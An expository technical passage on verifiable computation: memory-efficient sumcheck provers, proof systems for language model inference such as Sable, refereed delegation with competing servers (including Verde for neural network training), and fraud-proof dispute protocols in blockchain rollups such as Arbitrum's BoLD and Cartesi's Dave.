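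*Time-Space Trade-Offs for Sumcheck* (Baweja, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) gives a prover whose memory use can be reduced by increasing its running time. For a single multilinear polynomial and any k ≥ 1, the prover takes O(kN) time and O(N^(1/k)) memory, so a larger k saves memory but takes more time. The paper also proves that this trade-off is optimal for a class of provers that includes all known ones.

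The prover can achieve these bounds by generating the table k times, for instance by rerunning the program, and handling 1/k of the rounds each time. With the eight-entry table and k = 3, each pass handles one round. In the second pass, the prover multiplies the entries in the first half by 1 − 10 = −9 and those in the second half by 10. The entries with x₂ = 0 then add up to −9·(3 + 1) + 10·(5 + 9) = 104 = 3, and those with x₂ = 1 add up to −9·(4 + 1) + 10·(2 + 6) = 35. These are the same sums as before, but the prover stores only two running totals. For N = 2³⁰ and k = 2, it stores tens of thousands of values instead of a billion.

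Products are harder, because the prover cannot add up the entries of each table before multiplying them. For products of a few polynomials, Baweja and colleagues give a prover that runs in O(N·(log log N + k)) time with the same amount of memory. In their tests, it used up to 120 times less memory than the linear-time prover and took less than twice as long.

Dao and colleagues compared an improved version of the low-memory prover with a linear-time prover on one of the sumchecks needed to prove a chain of 8,192 hashes. The linear-time prover took 2.1 seconds and used 8.6 gigabytes of additional memory, while the low-memory prover took 5.6 seconds and used 18 megabytes.

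### Committing to the computation

GKR needs separate rounds for every layer, so it is still a poor fit for deep circuits. Spartan and similar systems avoid this by having the prover commit to a record of the whole computation, which is correct if it satisfies a set of equations. Let E(x) be the error in equation x, which is zero if the record satisfies that equation. The verifier picks a random point w, and the prover uses sumcheck to show that the extension of E is zero at w. If even one equation fails, the extension is almost certainly nonzero at w. One sumcheck therefore covers all the equations, whatever the depth of the circuit.

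At the end of the sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of the record's extension at a random point, which it gets through a *polynomial commitment*. The prover first sends a short string that fixes the polynomial, and can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses. Using this commitment makes the protocol an argument rather than a proof.

Some polynomial commitments use elliptic curves, which allow short proofs but require fields of about 256 bits. Others use hash trees. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for neural networks, uses hash trees. The prover encodes its tables with an error-correcting code, so that changing a table entry changes many positions in the encoding, and builds hash trees over the encodings. To prove a value, the prover folds the tables and their encodings with the same challenges, and the verifier checks the folding at randomly chosen positions.

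Committing to data takes a lot of computation, so designers try to commit to as little as possible. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, argues that the fastest systems use sumcheck to reduce the prover's two main sources of work, which are committing to data and proving that the data are well-formed. With one technique he surveys, the *virtual polynomial*, the prover doesn't commit to a table if it can express the table in terms of data it has already committed to. When the verifier needs a value of the table's extension, another sumcheck reduces checking that value to checking values of the committed data. GKR treats every layer between the input and the output this way.

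### Lookups and small fields

Additions and multiplications are easy to express as polynomials, but comparing numbers, rounding them or combining their bits takes many equations. A *lookup argument* replaces these equations with a precomputed table of correct results. The prover shows that every result it used appears in the table.

Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the prover looked up 4, 1 and 4. It states that it used 1 once, 4 twice and the others never. The verifier then checks the following equation at a random X:

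1/(X − 4) + 1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 4) = 1/(X − 1) + 2/(X − 4)

If the prover had used 5 instead of 1, the left side would contain the fraction 1/(X − 5), and nothing on the right could match it. For long lists, GKR can prove the two sums with a circuit that adds the fractions in pairs. This method, called LogUp, fails if there are too many lookups. In the field with 101 elements, 101 copies of 1/(X − 5) add up to zero, so a prover could use the wrong value 101 times without changing the sum. One of Sable's proofs needs 108 billion lookups, but its field has only about two billion elements, so Sable splits the lookups into 103 groups.

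Small fields like this one make the prover faster because each element fits into 32 bits. The challenges must still come from a much larger field to keep the soundness error low, so Sable takes them from an extension of the small field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Sums must also stay below the size of the small field, because if one wrapped around, a false equation between integers could become true in the field. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, not far below that limit, so Sable also proves bounds that rule out wraparound.

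Systems with 256-bit fields can also save time, because the original tables often contain only small integers. Dao and colleagues measured 0.36 nanoseconds for multiplying two small integers and 10.5 nanoseconds for two elements of such a field. The entries become large once the prover folds in the first random challenge, but the first three rounds account for seven eighths of the entries the prover processes. Dao and colleagues therefore prepare the messages for several early rounds together, using mostly small integers, and insert the challenges afterwards. This made one sumcheck four to six times faster when there was enough memory.

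### Virtual machines

The most general systems prove that a processor ran a program correctly, so developers can compile ordinary code instead of designing a circuit for every computation. These systems are called *zero-knowledge virtual machines*, although, despite the name, some do not hide the program's secret inputs.

Jolt is a virtual machine for the RISC-V instruction set that relies mainly on sumcheck. It proves equations with Spartan and the results of instructions with lookups. A complete table for a two-input operation on 64-bit words would have 2¹²⁸ entries, too many to write down. Lasso, a lookup argument published alongside Jolt, avoids building this table for operations that split into smaller ones. For example, eight lookups in a table covering all 65,536 pairs of bytes are enough to find which bits differ between two 64-bit words. Other sumchecks prove that each read from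 memory returns the value last written there.

### Measured overheads

Dao and colleagues tested Jolt on a chain of SHA-256 hashes, using a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max processor and 64 gigabytes of memory. Proving about 34 million (2²⁵) processor cycles took 51 seconds and 28 gigabytes of memory. They did not time the program without the proof, but a processor core that executes four billion instructions per second would run it in about 8 milliseconds. By this estimate, proving takes about 6,000 times as long as running the program. The ratio would be higher if the program run without the proof used the special SHA-256 instructions that many processors have.

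Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, tested Sable on the language model Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. The proof covers the whole computation from the prompt to the reply, including how the model chose each token. Both the prover and the plain computation ran on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor:

| Tokens | Plain computation | Proving | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 4,096 | 1.86 s | 92.5 s | 50 |
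| Four sequences of 4,096 | 5.60 s | 253 s | 45 |
| One sequence of 16,384 | 9.60 s | 398 s | 41 |

At public prices for renting the processor, the first proof costs 6.4 cents.

The overhead depends on which plain computation the prover is compared with. Standard software rounds differently depending on how it groups the operations, so Sable has to prove a version of the model that uses only integers. The table compares the prover with Solberg's own software for that version. Compared with fast standard software for the original model, the overhead for the first test is about 90. The integer version also scores slightly lower on the MMLU knowledge test, at 81.8 percent compared with 83.2 percent for the original.

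The overhead also depends on how much of the sequence is generated text. Each sequence in these tests has a long prompt and only 16 generated tokens. Models process prompts quickly but generate tokens one at a time, which takes Solberg's software about 37 milliseconds per token. If half of the 4,096 tokens were generated text, the plain computation would take about 77 seconds for a single user, while the proof would still take about 93 seconds, an overhead of only about 1.2. In practice, servers generate text for many users at once, which reduces the plain computation time per user, so the true overhead would be higher.

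Other reports are harder to compare. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, but the overhead can't be calculated from these rates without the time of the plain computation. Anthropic presents its own system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the model's weights, but according to Solberg, each proof checks only one token by default.

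Sable's first proof is 141 megabytes long, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor, ten times as long as the plain computation took on the graphics processor. The verifier still benefits, because it needs neither a graphics processor nor the 32 billion parameters. Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds, and plans to replace the proof with a shorter one showing that the verifier would accept the original.

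### Where the time goes now

Neural networks have a much lower overhead than general programs partly because most of their computation is matrix products. Proving a product takes little work beyond computing it. The remaining steps take more work to prove, especially softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, spent 56 to 64 percent of its proving time on softmax in tests with 512 tokens and models of just over a billion parameters. The main matrix products outside attention took 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59.

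Attention takes a larger share of the work in longer sequences because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. Solberg estimates that it accounts for about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens. One sequence of that length took 1.57 times as long to prove as four sequences of 4,096 tokens.

Commitments used to be the main bottleneck, but sumcheck now takes more time in some systems. Dao and colleagues found that sumchecks take 65 to 70 percent of Jolt's proving time for a billion cycles. In Sable, the stage that contains the sumchecks and lookup arguments takes about 64 percent of the time, and most of the rest goes to committing to the data and opening the commitments.

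The largest rounds take most of the time, as the folding method would suggest. In one layer of the model, Sable took about 400 milliseconds for 630 large rounds but only 80 milliseconds for 4,600 small ones. The large rounds of the lookup arguments already use 83 to 88 percent of the processor's memory bandwidth, so faster arithmetic alone would not speed them up much.

Memory also limits the prover. For 16,384 tokens, the prover's record has about 600 billion field elements, more than the machine can store. Sable therefore processes the model one layer at a time and recomputes parts of the record when it needs them. It still used 72 gibibytes of memory on the graphics processor and 175 on the host machine.

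Another way to reduce the prover's work is to check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a computation by a model with 7 billion parameters. In the paper's lightweight protocol, the prover builds a hash tree on the network's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only the values along a path through the network. Checking a single path can miss an error elsewhere, as the naive protocol for circuits can.

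## Refereed delegation with competing servers

A verifier that follows one path through a circuit can miss a false value, but a second server that has computed the true values can point it to the error. Take the circuit for 1·2 + 3·4 again. One server claims that the output is 15 and the products are 2 and 13, while a second claims that the output is 14 and the products are 2 and 12. Of the two products, they disagree only about the second, so the verifier asks both servers for its inputs. The first server says 3 and 38, and the second says 3 and 4. The verifier looks up the last input and finds a 4, so the first server lied.

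This works in a circuit of any depth D. If two servers disagree about a gate's value, the verifier compares their values for the gate's two children. If they disagree about a child, the verifier examines that child next. If they agree about both, the verifier computes the gate itself. It catches a liar after at most D steps. With one server, the chance of missing the lie could be as high as 1 − 2⁻ᴰ, but with two it is zero, even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

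However, a program that runs for a billion steps can become a circuit about a billion layers deep, and the servers might disagree all the way down. A practical protocol has to find the disagreement faster.

### The refereed model

In *refereed delegation*, a client gives the same computation to two or more servers and acts as referee if their answers differ. If at least one server is honest, the client gets the correct answer, except perhaps with a small probability. The client doesn't need to know which server is honest, and the guarantee holds even if, for example, nine of ten servers lie and coordinate their lies.

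Multi-prover proofs, such as the one Nisan announced for the permanent in 1989, instead assume that the provers cannot communicate with each other. The verifier relies on this because all the provers may be lying together. Chen, McCauley and Singh describe multi-prover proofs as games of cooperation and refereed games as games of conflict.

### Bisecting a long computation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, gave a refereed protocol for any efficiently computable function. It finds the first disagreement by bisection:

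1. Both servers run the program and send their answers. If the answers match, the client accepts.
2. Otherwise, the client asks each server for the root of a hash tree over its configuration halfway through. If the roots match, the dispute lies in the second half, and if not, in the first. The client repeats this on the disputed half until a single step is left. The servers then agree on the root before that step and disagree on the root after it.
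3. The client asks for the parts of the configuration that the step uses, usually a few memory cells, with their paths to the agreed root. It carries out the step, computes the new root from the same paths, and rejects any server that sent a different one.

For example, suppose a program starts with 2 and replaces x with 3x + 1 eight times, in the field with 101 elements:

| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
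|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 2 | 7 | 22 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| Server B | 2 | 7 | 22 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 49 |

The client compares the servers' values after four steps, and both are 0. After six steps, server A reports 4 and server B reports 5, so the client checks the values after five steps, and both are 1. It then computes the sixth step itself, gets 3·1 + 1 = 4, and rejects server B.

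B could try to mislead the client by claiming that the value after four steps was 9. The dispute would then move to the first half, but B would still lose. In every round, the servers agree about the start of the disputed stretch and disagree about its end. Because A is honest, the agreed start is correct and B's version of the end is false, so B's account must contain a false step in between, and B's claims can only affect where the client finds it.

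A computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, takes 40 rounds of bisection. The client can save rounds by dividing the disputed stretch into more than two parts and asking for the roots at all the dividing points. With 32-byte hashes, the cost is:

| Parts per round | Rounds | Hashes from each server | Bytes from each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1,280 |
| 32 | 8 | 248 | 7,936 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 4,092 | 130,944 |
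| 1,048,576 | 2 | 2,097,150 | 67 million |

Dividing into 1,024 parts takes a tenth of the rounds and about 100 times as many hashes, but this is still little data. The last step adds a few kilobytes at most. If the memory has a billion cells, each path contains 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

*Specular* (2022) notes that none of this adds any overhead when the servers agree. The servers never have to rewrite the computation as polynomials or as a PCP, so most of their work is running the program. The client's main cost is paying at least two servers to run it. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, describes a prototype called Quin that referees ordinary Windows programs, and reports tests of it on commercial cloud servers. The client only has to be able to check a single step, which in principle could even be a question to a human judge.

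### What the hashes do

The hash trees let the client compare configurations of many gigabytes without receiving them. They also prevent a cheating server from agreeing to the true root before the disputed step and then opening it to a false memory cell that would make the step produce the server's false result. As in Kilian's argument, this requires a collision-resistant hash function and servers with bounded computing power.

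If more than two servers give different answers, the client can settle the disputes one pair at a time and drop each loser. An honest server never loses, so it remains at the end, and k different answers take at most k − 1 disputes. One server can defend an answer for all the servers that gave it, but this needs care because a dishonest server could give the correct answer and then lose on purpose.

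### One round without cryptography

For shallow circuits, the client needs neither the hash function nor the long exchange. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives a protocol in which the client sends each server one message and gets one reply. The protocol is sound even against servers with unlimited computing power, whereas all one-round protocols then known for a single server relied on cryptography. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) presents a similar protocol, found independently. Both protocols build on GKR and on earlier work by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian.

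In GKR, the verifier must reveal its challenges one at a time. With two servers, the client can send everything at once if it hides each test point from the server whose polynomial it will test there.

In the GKR example, the client knows the inputs, so it can compute that their extension has the value 78 at (22, 33). Suppose it asks server A for the extension along the line (2 + 2t, 3 + 3t), and A replies with 8 + 7t. The client tests this at t = 10, which gives the point (22, 33), and gets 78. A didn't know which point would be tested, so its polynomial is very probably correct everywhere, including at t = 0 and t = 1, where it gives 8 and 15. From these two values the client computes that the last sumcheck polynomial for the layer above must equal 7 at the challenge 6. It uses this to test the polynomial 82X² + 31X from server B, which doesn't know that the challenge is 6.

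The client works up from the input to the output in this way, while GKR works down from the output. Each polynomial that passes its test supplies a correct value for testing the next one, and the first polynomial that fails shows which server lied. However, the question for one layer can reveal a test point for another. Kol and Raz solve this by asking for values along random lines and curves that pass through the points the client needs, so that neither server can tell where the client will test its replies.

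For a circuit with S gates and depth D, the one-round protocol exchanges D times a power of log S bits. With r rounds, the factor D shrinks to D^(1/r), so for a circuit with 1,048,576 layers it is 1,024 with two rounds and 32 with four. With about log D/log log S rounds, the communication is a power of log S, whereas GKR takes at least D rounds.

Every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits with a suitable short description, so the protocol applies to all of P. With enough rounds, the client needs n times a power of log n steps to evaluate the input's extension at one point, and little time for anything else. Two competing servers therefore allow near-linear verification for all of P without cryptography. Whether this is possible with a single prover is an open question.

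The memory obstacle does not apply here because the client's messages are private. A server that cannot see the client's messages to its rival must give the same reply in every conversation that looks the same to it, so choosing the best reply at each branching point separately no longer gives its best strategy.

Feige and Kilian had already determined how powerful such games are when the honest prover can have unlimited computing power. Kol and Raz summarize these results, which build on a model introduced by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. Games with one round decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as interactive proofs with a single prover. Games with polynomially many rounds decide exactly the problems solvable in exponential time. Two provers that cooperate but cannot communicate can do still more, since they can prove any statement that has a certificate checkable in exponential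 time.

### Training and running neural networks

*Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocols is used commercially in an application where self-interested provers compete. It cites *Verde* (2025), in which Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues adapted bisection to neural networks. Verde can referee both the training and the ordinary use of a network.

A weak client can't repeat even a single training step of a large model, because the step changes gigabytes of data. Verde therefore narrows the dispute in two phases. In the first, the servers save N checkpoints during training, each containing the model's weights and the training algorithm's state. Because N is small, they send the hashes of all N checkpoints at once instead of bisecting. They then rerun only the training between the last checkpoint they agree on and the first they don't, saving checkpoints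 at shorter intervals, and repeat this until they have isolated one training step.

A larger N means less rerunning but more storage. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the servers repeat less than 6 percent of the training, and for a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights in those checkpoints alone take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, the servers repeat less than 1.1 percent but need a few terabytes. Hashing one checkpoint of such a model takes around 15 seconds, so hashing one after every training step would be slow.

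In the second phase, each server lists the operations in the disputed step, such as matrix products, with the hashes of their inputs and outputs. The hash of a checkpoint is the root of a hash tree over this list, so a server cannot change the list between the two phases. The client finds the first entry where the lists differ and looks at the difference:

- If the operation itself differs, the client checks it against the model's definition.
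- If an input differs, the client asks where the input came from. The servers agree on everything earlier, so only one of the two hashes can appear there.
- If only the output differs, the client runs the operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

### When honest servers disagree

All of this assumes that two honest servers get the same result down to the last bit. Neural networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel threads, and different processor models split them differently.

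Two honest servers with different hardware may round differently and so disagree almost immediately. Their hashes would look unrelated even if the numbers differed only in the last digit. The client would bisect to the first rounding difference, repeat that operation on its own machine, and reject an honest server whose result didn't match.

Arun and colleagues avoid this with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. In a matrix product, the processor can still compute different entries in parallel, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, this made running the model 58 percent slower and training it 67 percent slower on an A100 graphics processor. On the smaller T4, the slowdowns were 218 and 374 percent. The published version supported only 32-bit numbers and a single graphics processor per server, while large models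 are usually trained on many processors using numbers with fewer bits.

If two servers each take 1.6 times as long as usual, together they do 3.2 times the original work. Arun and colleagues compare this kind of overhead with a factor of at least 10,000 for cryptographic proofs. The gap has since narrowed, with Sable's overhead at a factor of about 50, but refereed delegation still requires much less work from the servers.

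Another method, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, computes in higher precision, rounds the results, and records the rounding decisions that could go either way, so that another server can copy them. According to Arun and colleagues, it slows training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, less than RepOps, but produces 18 megabytes of records per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also fails if an error is too large for the extra digits to absorb.

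*TAO* (2025) drops the requirement that results be identical. It accepts any result within a range around the expected one. Each type of operation has its own range, based on the floating-point standard and on measured errors. If a result falls outside its range, a dispute protocol with hash trees narrows the disagreement to one operation. The servers can use their normal software at full speed. But a cheating server can choose any result within the range, so the ranges have to be narrow.

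### If no server is honest

The guarantee fails if every server is dishonest. If they all send the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they send different wrong answers, the client exposes all but one of the servers and accepts the remaining server's answer. Arun and colleagues add that servers can fail together without conspiring, for instance if they rent machines in the same data center.

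A server may also have no reason to do the work. If the client pays whenever two answers match, both servers can skip the computation and agree on a made-up answer. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, propose a payment scheme that makes such an agreement unstable. Both servers get a modest payment if their reports match. If the reports differ, the client settles the dispute and pays the winner much more and the loser nothing.

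Suppose the computation costs a server $10, matching reports earn $15 each, and winning a dispute earns $100. Two honest servers make a profit of $5 each. If both send the same made-up answer, each makes $15, but either could make $90 by doing the computation and winning the dispute. If they make up different answers and each wins half the time, each expects $50, which is still less than the $90 from computing the true answer. If one server is honest, the other gets nothing by cheating. Kong and colleagues prove that with suitable payments, honest computation is the only equilibrium, meaning the only case where neither server can gain by changing its own strategy. In that equilibrium the client never has to settle a dispute.

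Each server must commit in advance to a hash tree over its entire computation, which multiplies its work by about log S, where S is the memory used. A client with many tasks can nearly halve the total work by giving most of them to only one server.

The scheme assumes that the servers cannot make binding agreements, such as a promise to share the winnings. It would also fail if both servers had the same owner. With the payments above, the owner could submit two different made-up answers and collect $100 for whichever won, without running the program.

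Opening the dispute to anyone makes it more likely that at least one participant is honest and independent. But an attacker can sign up under a thousand names and make an honest participant refute a thousand false claims. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) reduces this work with a knockout tournament, in which the false claims also eliminate one another. Against 1,023 false claims, the honest participant has to win 10 disputes instead of 1,023.

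## Fraud proofs in blockchain rollups

The best-known use of refereed delegation is in rollups, which handle transactions for a blockchain such as Ethereum. Ethereum has little capacity because every computer that maintains it repeats every transaction. A rollup publishes its users' transactions on Ethereum but runs them elsewhere. A participant then posts a deposit, called a bond, and an *assertion*, which is a short hash of the rollup's state after those transactions, on Ethereum. In an *optimistic* rollup, the assertion becomes final unless somebody challenges it within about a week. If somebody does, a program on Ethereum referees the dispute, and the loser forfeits its bond.

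As Arbitrum's documentation explains, users who move money from the rollup back to Ethereum must wait until the assertion covering their withdrawal is final. If a false assertion became final, an attacker could withdraw other people's money. The rollup Arbitrum One secured assets worth $9.72 billion in July 2026, according to *Monthly Updates* (2026) from L2BEAT, an independent rollup tracker.

### Down to one instruction

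Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrum*, proposed running programs off the blockchain and using it only to settle disputes. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, describe the version of Arbitrum that went live in 2020, which settles disputes by bisection. Only the defender of an assertion posts hashes, and the challenger picks the half of the computation it disputes. When a single machine instruction is left, the defender posts a *one-step proof*, which lets the program on Ethereum run that instruction and determine the winner. A dispute over 2⁶⁹ steps, the most that Arbitrum's current protocol allows, takes 69 halvings.

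Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for every operation and every byte, so the last step has to be small. Arbitrum's designers built a special virtual machine for this purpose. According to *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution*, the machine's one-step proofs are usually about 200 bytes long and never more than 500.

Optimism, another large rollup, uses an ordinary instruction set instead. Its fault-proof system runs the rollup's program on a simulated MIPS processor, and Optimism's contract on Ethereum can execute a single MIPS instruction. Any number of people can join a dispute. Players attack the claim about the midpoint if they think the error lies before it, and defend the claim if they think the error lies after it. Each move requires a separate bond, which a player can win by refuting the move.

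This rule creates extra work for honest players, because a cheater can counter its own false move to get its bond back. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* calls such counters freeloader claims. They cannot change the outcome, but honest players still have to answer them to keep cheating from becoming cheaper.

### Censorship and delay

The protocols in the previous section assume that the client receives every message. On a blockchain, an attacker may be able to keep an honest player's moves off the chain, for instance by bribing those who decide which transactions to include. Rollup designers usually assume that an attacker could do this for up to a week in total before Ethereum's users stepped in.

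Allowing a week for every move would make a dispute last for months. Arbitrum's first protocol instead gave each player a chess clock with a week plus a few hours, which ran only when that player had to move. An honest player could then survive a week of censorship, whether it came all at once or in pieces, but would lose by default if the censorship lasted longer than the clock allowed.

Some rollups settle their disputes on another rollup instead of Ethereum. There, a faulty or hostile operator could delay each move by 24 hours, so a dispute with 50 moves could take 50 days. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* describes a remedy that shortens the permitted delay once an operator has used up a fixed allowance.

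Attackers can also cause delay without censorship. In the first Arbitrum protocol, each player could take part in only one dispute at a time. Suppose an attacker posts ten bonds under different names, one on a false assertion and nine on the true one. The player backing the false assertion first disputes the other nine, who lose on purpose and as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that N bonds can cause a delay of about 2N challenge periods, so ten bonds could block withdrawals for about 20 weeks. Running all disputes at once would prevent this, but M honest players and N attackers could have MN disputes. Arbitrum therefore let only a fixed list of known parties take part.

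### BoLD

BoLD, which replaced that protocol, prevents players from defending a true assertion with incorrect moves. A player commits to a hash tree over all the intermediate states, not just the last one, and every later move must match this commitment. This leaves only one correct move at each point, which anyone can make. Honest players can therefore continue each other's disputes without trusting each other, and they need only one bond on the true assertion.

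BoLD also has no separate duels. Each assertion has a timer that runs while no rival assertion challenges it, and the assertion wins when its timer reaches about a week. A challenge on the last day of the first week can therefore delay the win to 14 days, however many false assertions there are.

Hashing the state after every instruction would take too long, so the players narrow the dispute in levels, as Verde does with its checkpoints. In Alvarez and colleagues' example of a 2⁵⁵-step computation, the first level needs 2³⁰ hashes and the second needs 2²⁵. Arbitrum uses three levels and requires a bond at each, with 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for an assertion, 555 ETH at the second level and 79 ETH at the third.

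The bonds shrink because an attacker with N false claims at one level can force the honest side to post N bonds at the next level. If an attacker posts 100 false assertions, it loses 360,000 ETH. The honest side needs 3,600 ETH for its own assertion and up to 55,500 ETH for the disputes, plus fees. It gets the bonds back if it wins, but it must have the money while the dispute lasts.

Arbitrum calculates that attackers have to spend $6.46 for every dollar defenders spend, even when fees are very high. At that ratio, defenders would need about $155 million to stop a billion-dollar attack. The *BoLD FAQ* uses a round ratio of ten and estimates about $100 million. A ratio of 1,000 would require a first bond of a million ETH.

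### Cartesi's tournaments

Cartesi's protocols keep the defender's costs much lower but take longer. Each round of the knockout tournament in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* has to include time for possible censorship. With eight false assertions, Alvarez and colleagues find that such a tournament could take five weeks, compared with two for BoLD. With two levels of detail, it could take 16 weeks even without censorship.

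*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) shortens the tournament by counting a claim's failures instead of eliminating it after the first one. With the recommended settings, a round lasts 18 hours. The protocol divides the claims into groups of four, and each claim plays the other three in its group. Every claim that fails to win its group gets a mark, and a claim with 21 marks is eliminated. An attacker has to censor the honest side for at least eight hours to make the honest claim fail once, so a week of censorship delays that claim without defeating it. The protocol groups claims with similar numbers of marks together, which stops an attacker from sacrificing half of its claims to keep the other half free of marks.

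Suppose an attacker posts a million false claims with a bond of 3 ETH each. Without censorship, the dispute takes about 47 rounds, or 35 days. The defender plays three matches per round at 0.05 ETH per match, for a total of about 7 ETH, and needs about 10 ETH including its own bond. The attacker loses 3 million ETH. If the attacker also uses its full week of censorship, the dispute can last about 50 days.

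Nehab and colleagues compare the protocols under an attack of this size:

| Protocol | Defender's bond | Defender's other costs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesi's earlier tournament, one level | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels (as on Arbitrum One) | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |

The one-level protocols stop at a step much larger than a single instruction. The winner then proves that step with a validity proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation is correct. This makes the comparison with three-level BoLD, which needs no such proofs, somewhat unfair. Nehab and colleagues cite an estimate that the defender in Optimism's system needs at least 51 percent of what the attacker is willing to lose.

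In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup defends BoLD, which he helped design. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond and P the cost of answering one false claim. The attacker can post T/B claims, so the defender needs up to (T/B)·P + B. Setting B = √(TP) minimizes this amount, at 2√(TP). With T = 3 million ETH and P = 1.3 ETH, the best bond for one-level BoLD is about 2,000 ETH, and the defender needs about 4,000 ETH. In Dave, the defender's cost grows only with log T, so Dave is far cheaper to defend.

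Shoup's main objection to Dave is that causing delay costs too little. A single bond of 3 ETH adds 1.75 days of delay. If everyone wanted to withdraw from Arbitrum One at once, about a million ETH would be stuck for those extra days, costing users about 200 ETH at 5 percent annual interest. At an average rate of withdrawals, however, Shoup puts the loss at only 1.4 ETH, which is less than Dave's bond. The right bond size therefore depends on the volume of withdrawals the designer wants to protect against.

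### Paying for defense and checking

Arbitrum sized its largest bond for the worst case, in which an attacker delays every withdrawal. In October 2024, its bridge to Ethereum held about $3.4 billion, and delaying all of it for a week would have cost users about $3.27 million in lost interest at 5 percent a year. The bond of 3,600 ETH was then worth about $9 million. Few people can lock up that much, so Arbitrum lets strangers pool their money in a contract that can only back a particular assertion. It also proposes paying the participant who posts assertions 3 to 4 percent annual interest on the bond, or about 108 to 144 ETH a year.

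If the honest side received an attacker's confiscated bonds, the attacker could also post the bond for the true assertion, lose to itself and get most of its money back. It would have delayed everyone's withdrawals for little more than the fees. Arbitrum therefore sends the confiscated money to its treasury and pays only 1 percent to those who put up challenge bonds for the honest side. The treasury can refund their fees, but they pay for their own computing, which costs about $2.50 per challenge.

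Refunding the smaller bonds also takes additional steps. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD*, the contract establishes which assertion is true by the end, but not which of these bonds supported true claims.

A different problem arises when nobody attacks. Suppose checking an assertion costs $1 and exposing a false one earns $1,000. Checking is profitable only if more than one assertion in 1,000 is false. If everybody checks, nobody gains by cheating, so false assertions disappear and checkers have a reason to stop. Once enough of them stop, cheating becomes profitable again. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling (2022)* points out that even cheap checking costs more than assuming somebody else has checked.

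Akaki Mamageishvili and Edward Felten found, in research summarized in Arbitrum's documentation, that steady checking is an equilibrium only if checkers are paid to check. Truebit, a 2017 design by Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner, occasionally inserts wrong answers on purpose and pays a jackpot to those who find them. Arbitrum is considering "attention challenges", which would reward validators for showing that they had checked. For now it relies mostly on people who have money on the rollup and would lose it if a false assertion went through. Every Arbitrum node also checks assertions by default and needs no bond to do so, which makes checking nearly free for anyone who already runs a node.

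### The record so far

Optimism opened challenges in its software, the OP Stack, to everyone on June 10, 2024, according to Metal L2's *Fault proofs explainer*. In August, after audits found flaws in the new system, Optimism went back to a fixed list of participants. It reopened the system the next month, after an upgrade.

BoLD went live on Arbitrum One and the smaller Arbitrum Nova on February 12, 2025, but only Arbitrum One dropped its list of approved validators. Nova held about $46 million, so bonds of several million dollars would have tied up a large share of its money, while smaller bonds would have made delay attacks cheap. Arbitrum's *BoLD adoption for Orbit chains* recommends that other rollups built on Arbitrum software also keep their lists.

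No published count of real disputes on these systems seems to exist. A commenter on Shoup's note said that the bisection game is "really not happening". This fits the theory, since an attacker who expects to lose has little reason to try, but it also means that the protocols have had little testing against determined, well-funded attackers.

Partly for this reason, both projects keep a group of people who can intervene. Arbitrum's Security Council can override any decision and change the system immediately, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum's BoLD Journey Forward*. On OP Stack rollups, a Guardian can pause withdrawals, cancel individual disputes or switch to another dispute system, as Base's *Bridge Integration* explains. Optimism's contracts also hold the bonds for a while after a dispute, leaving time to correct errors.

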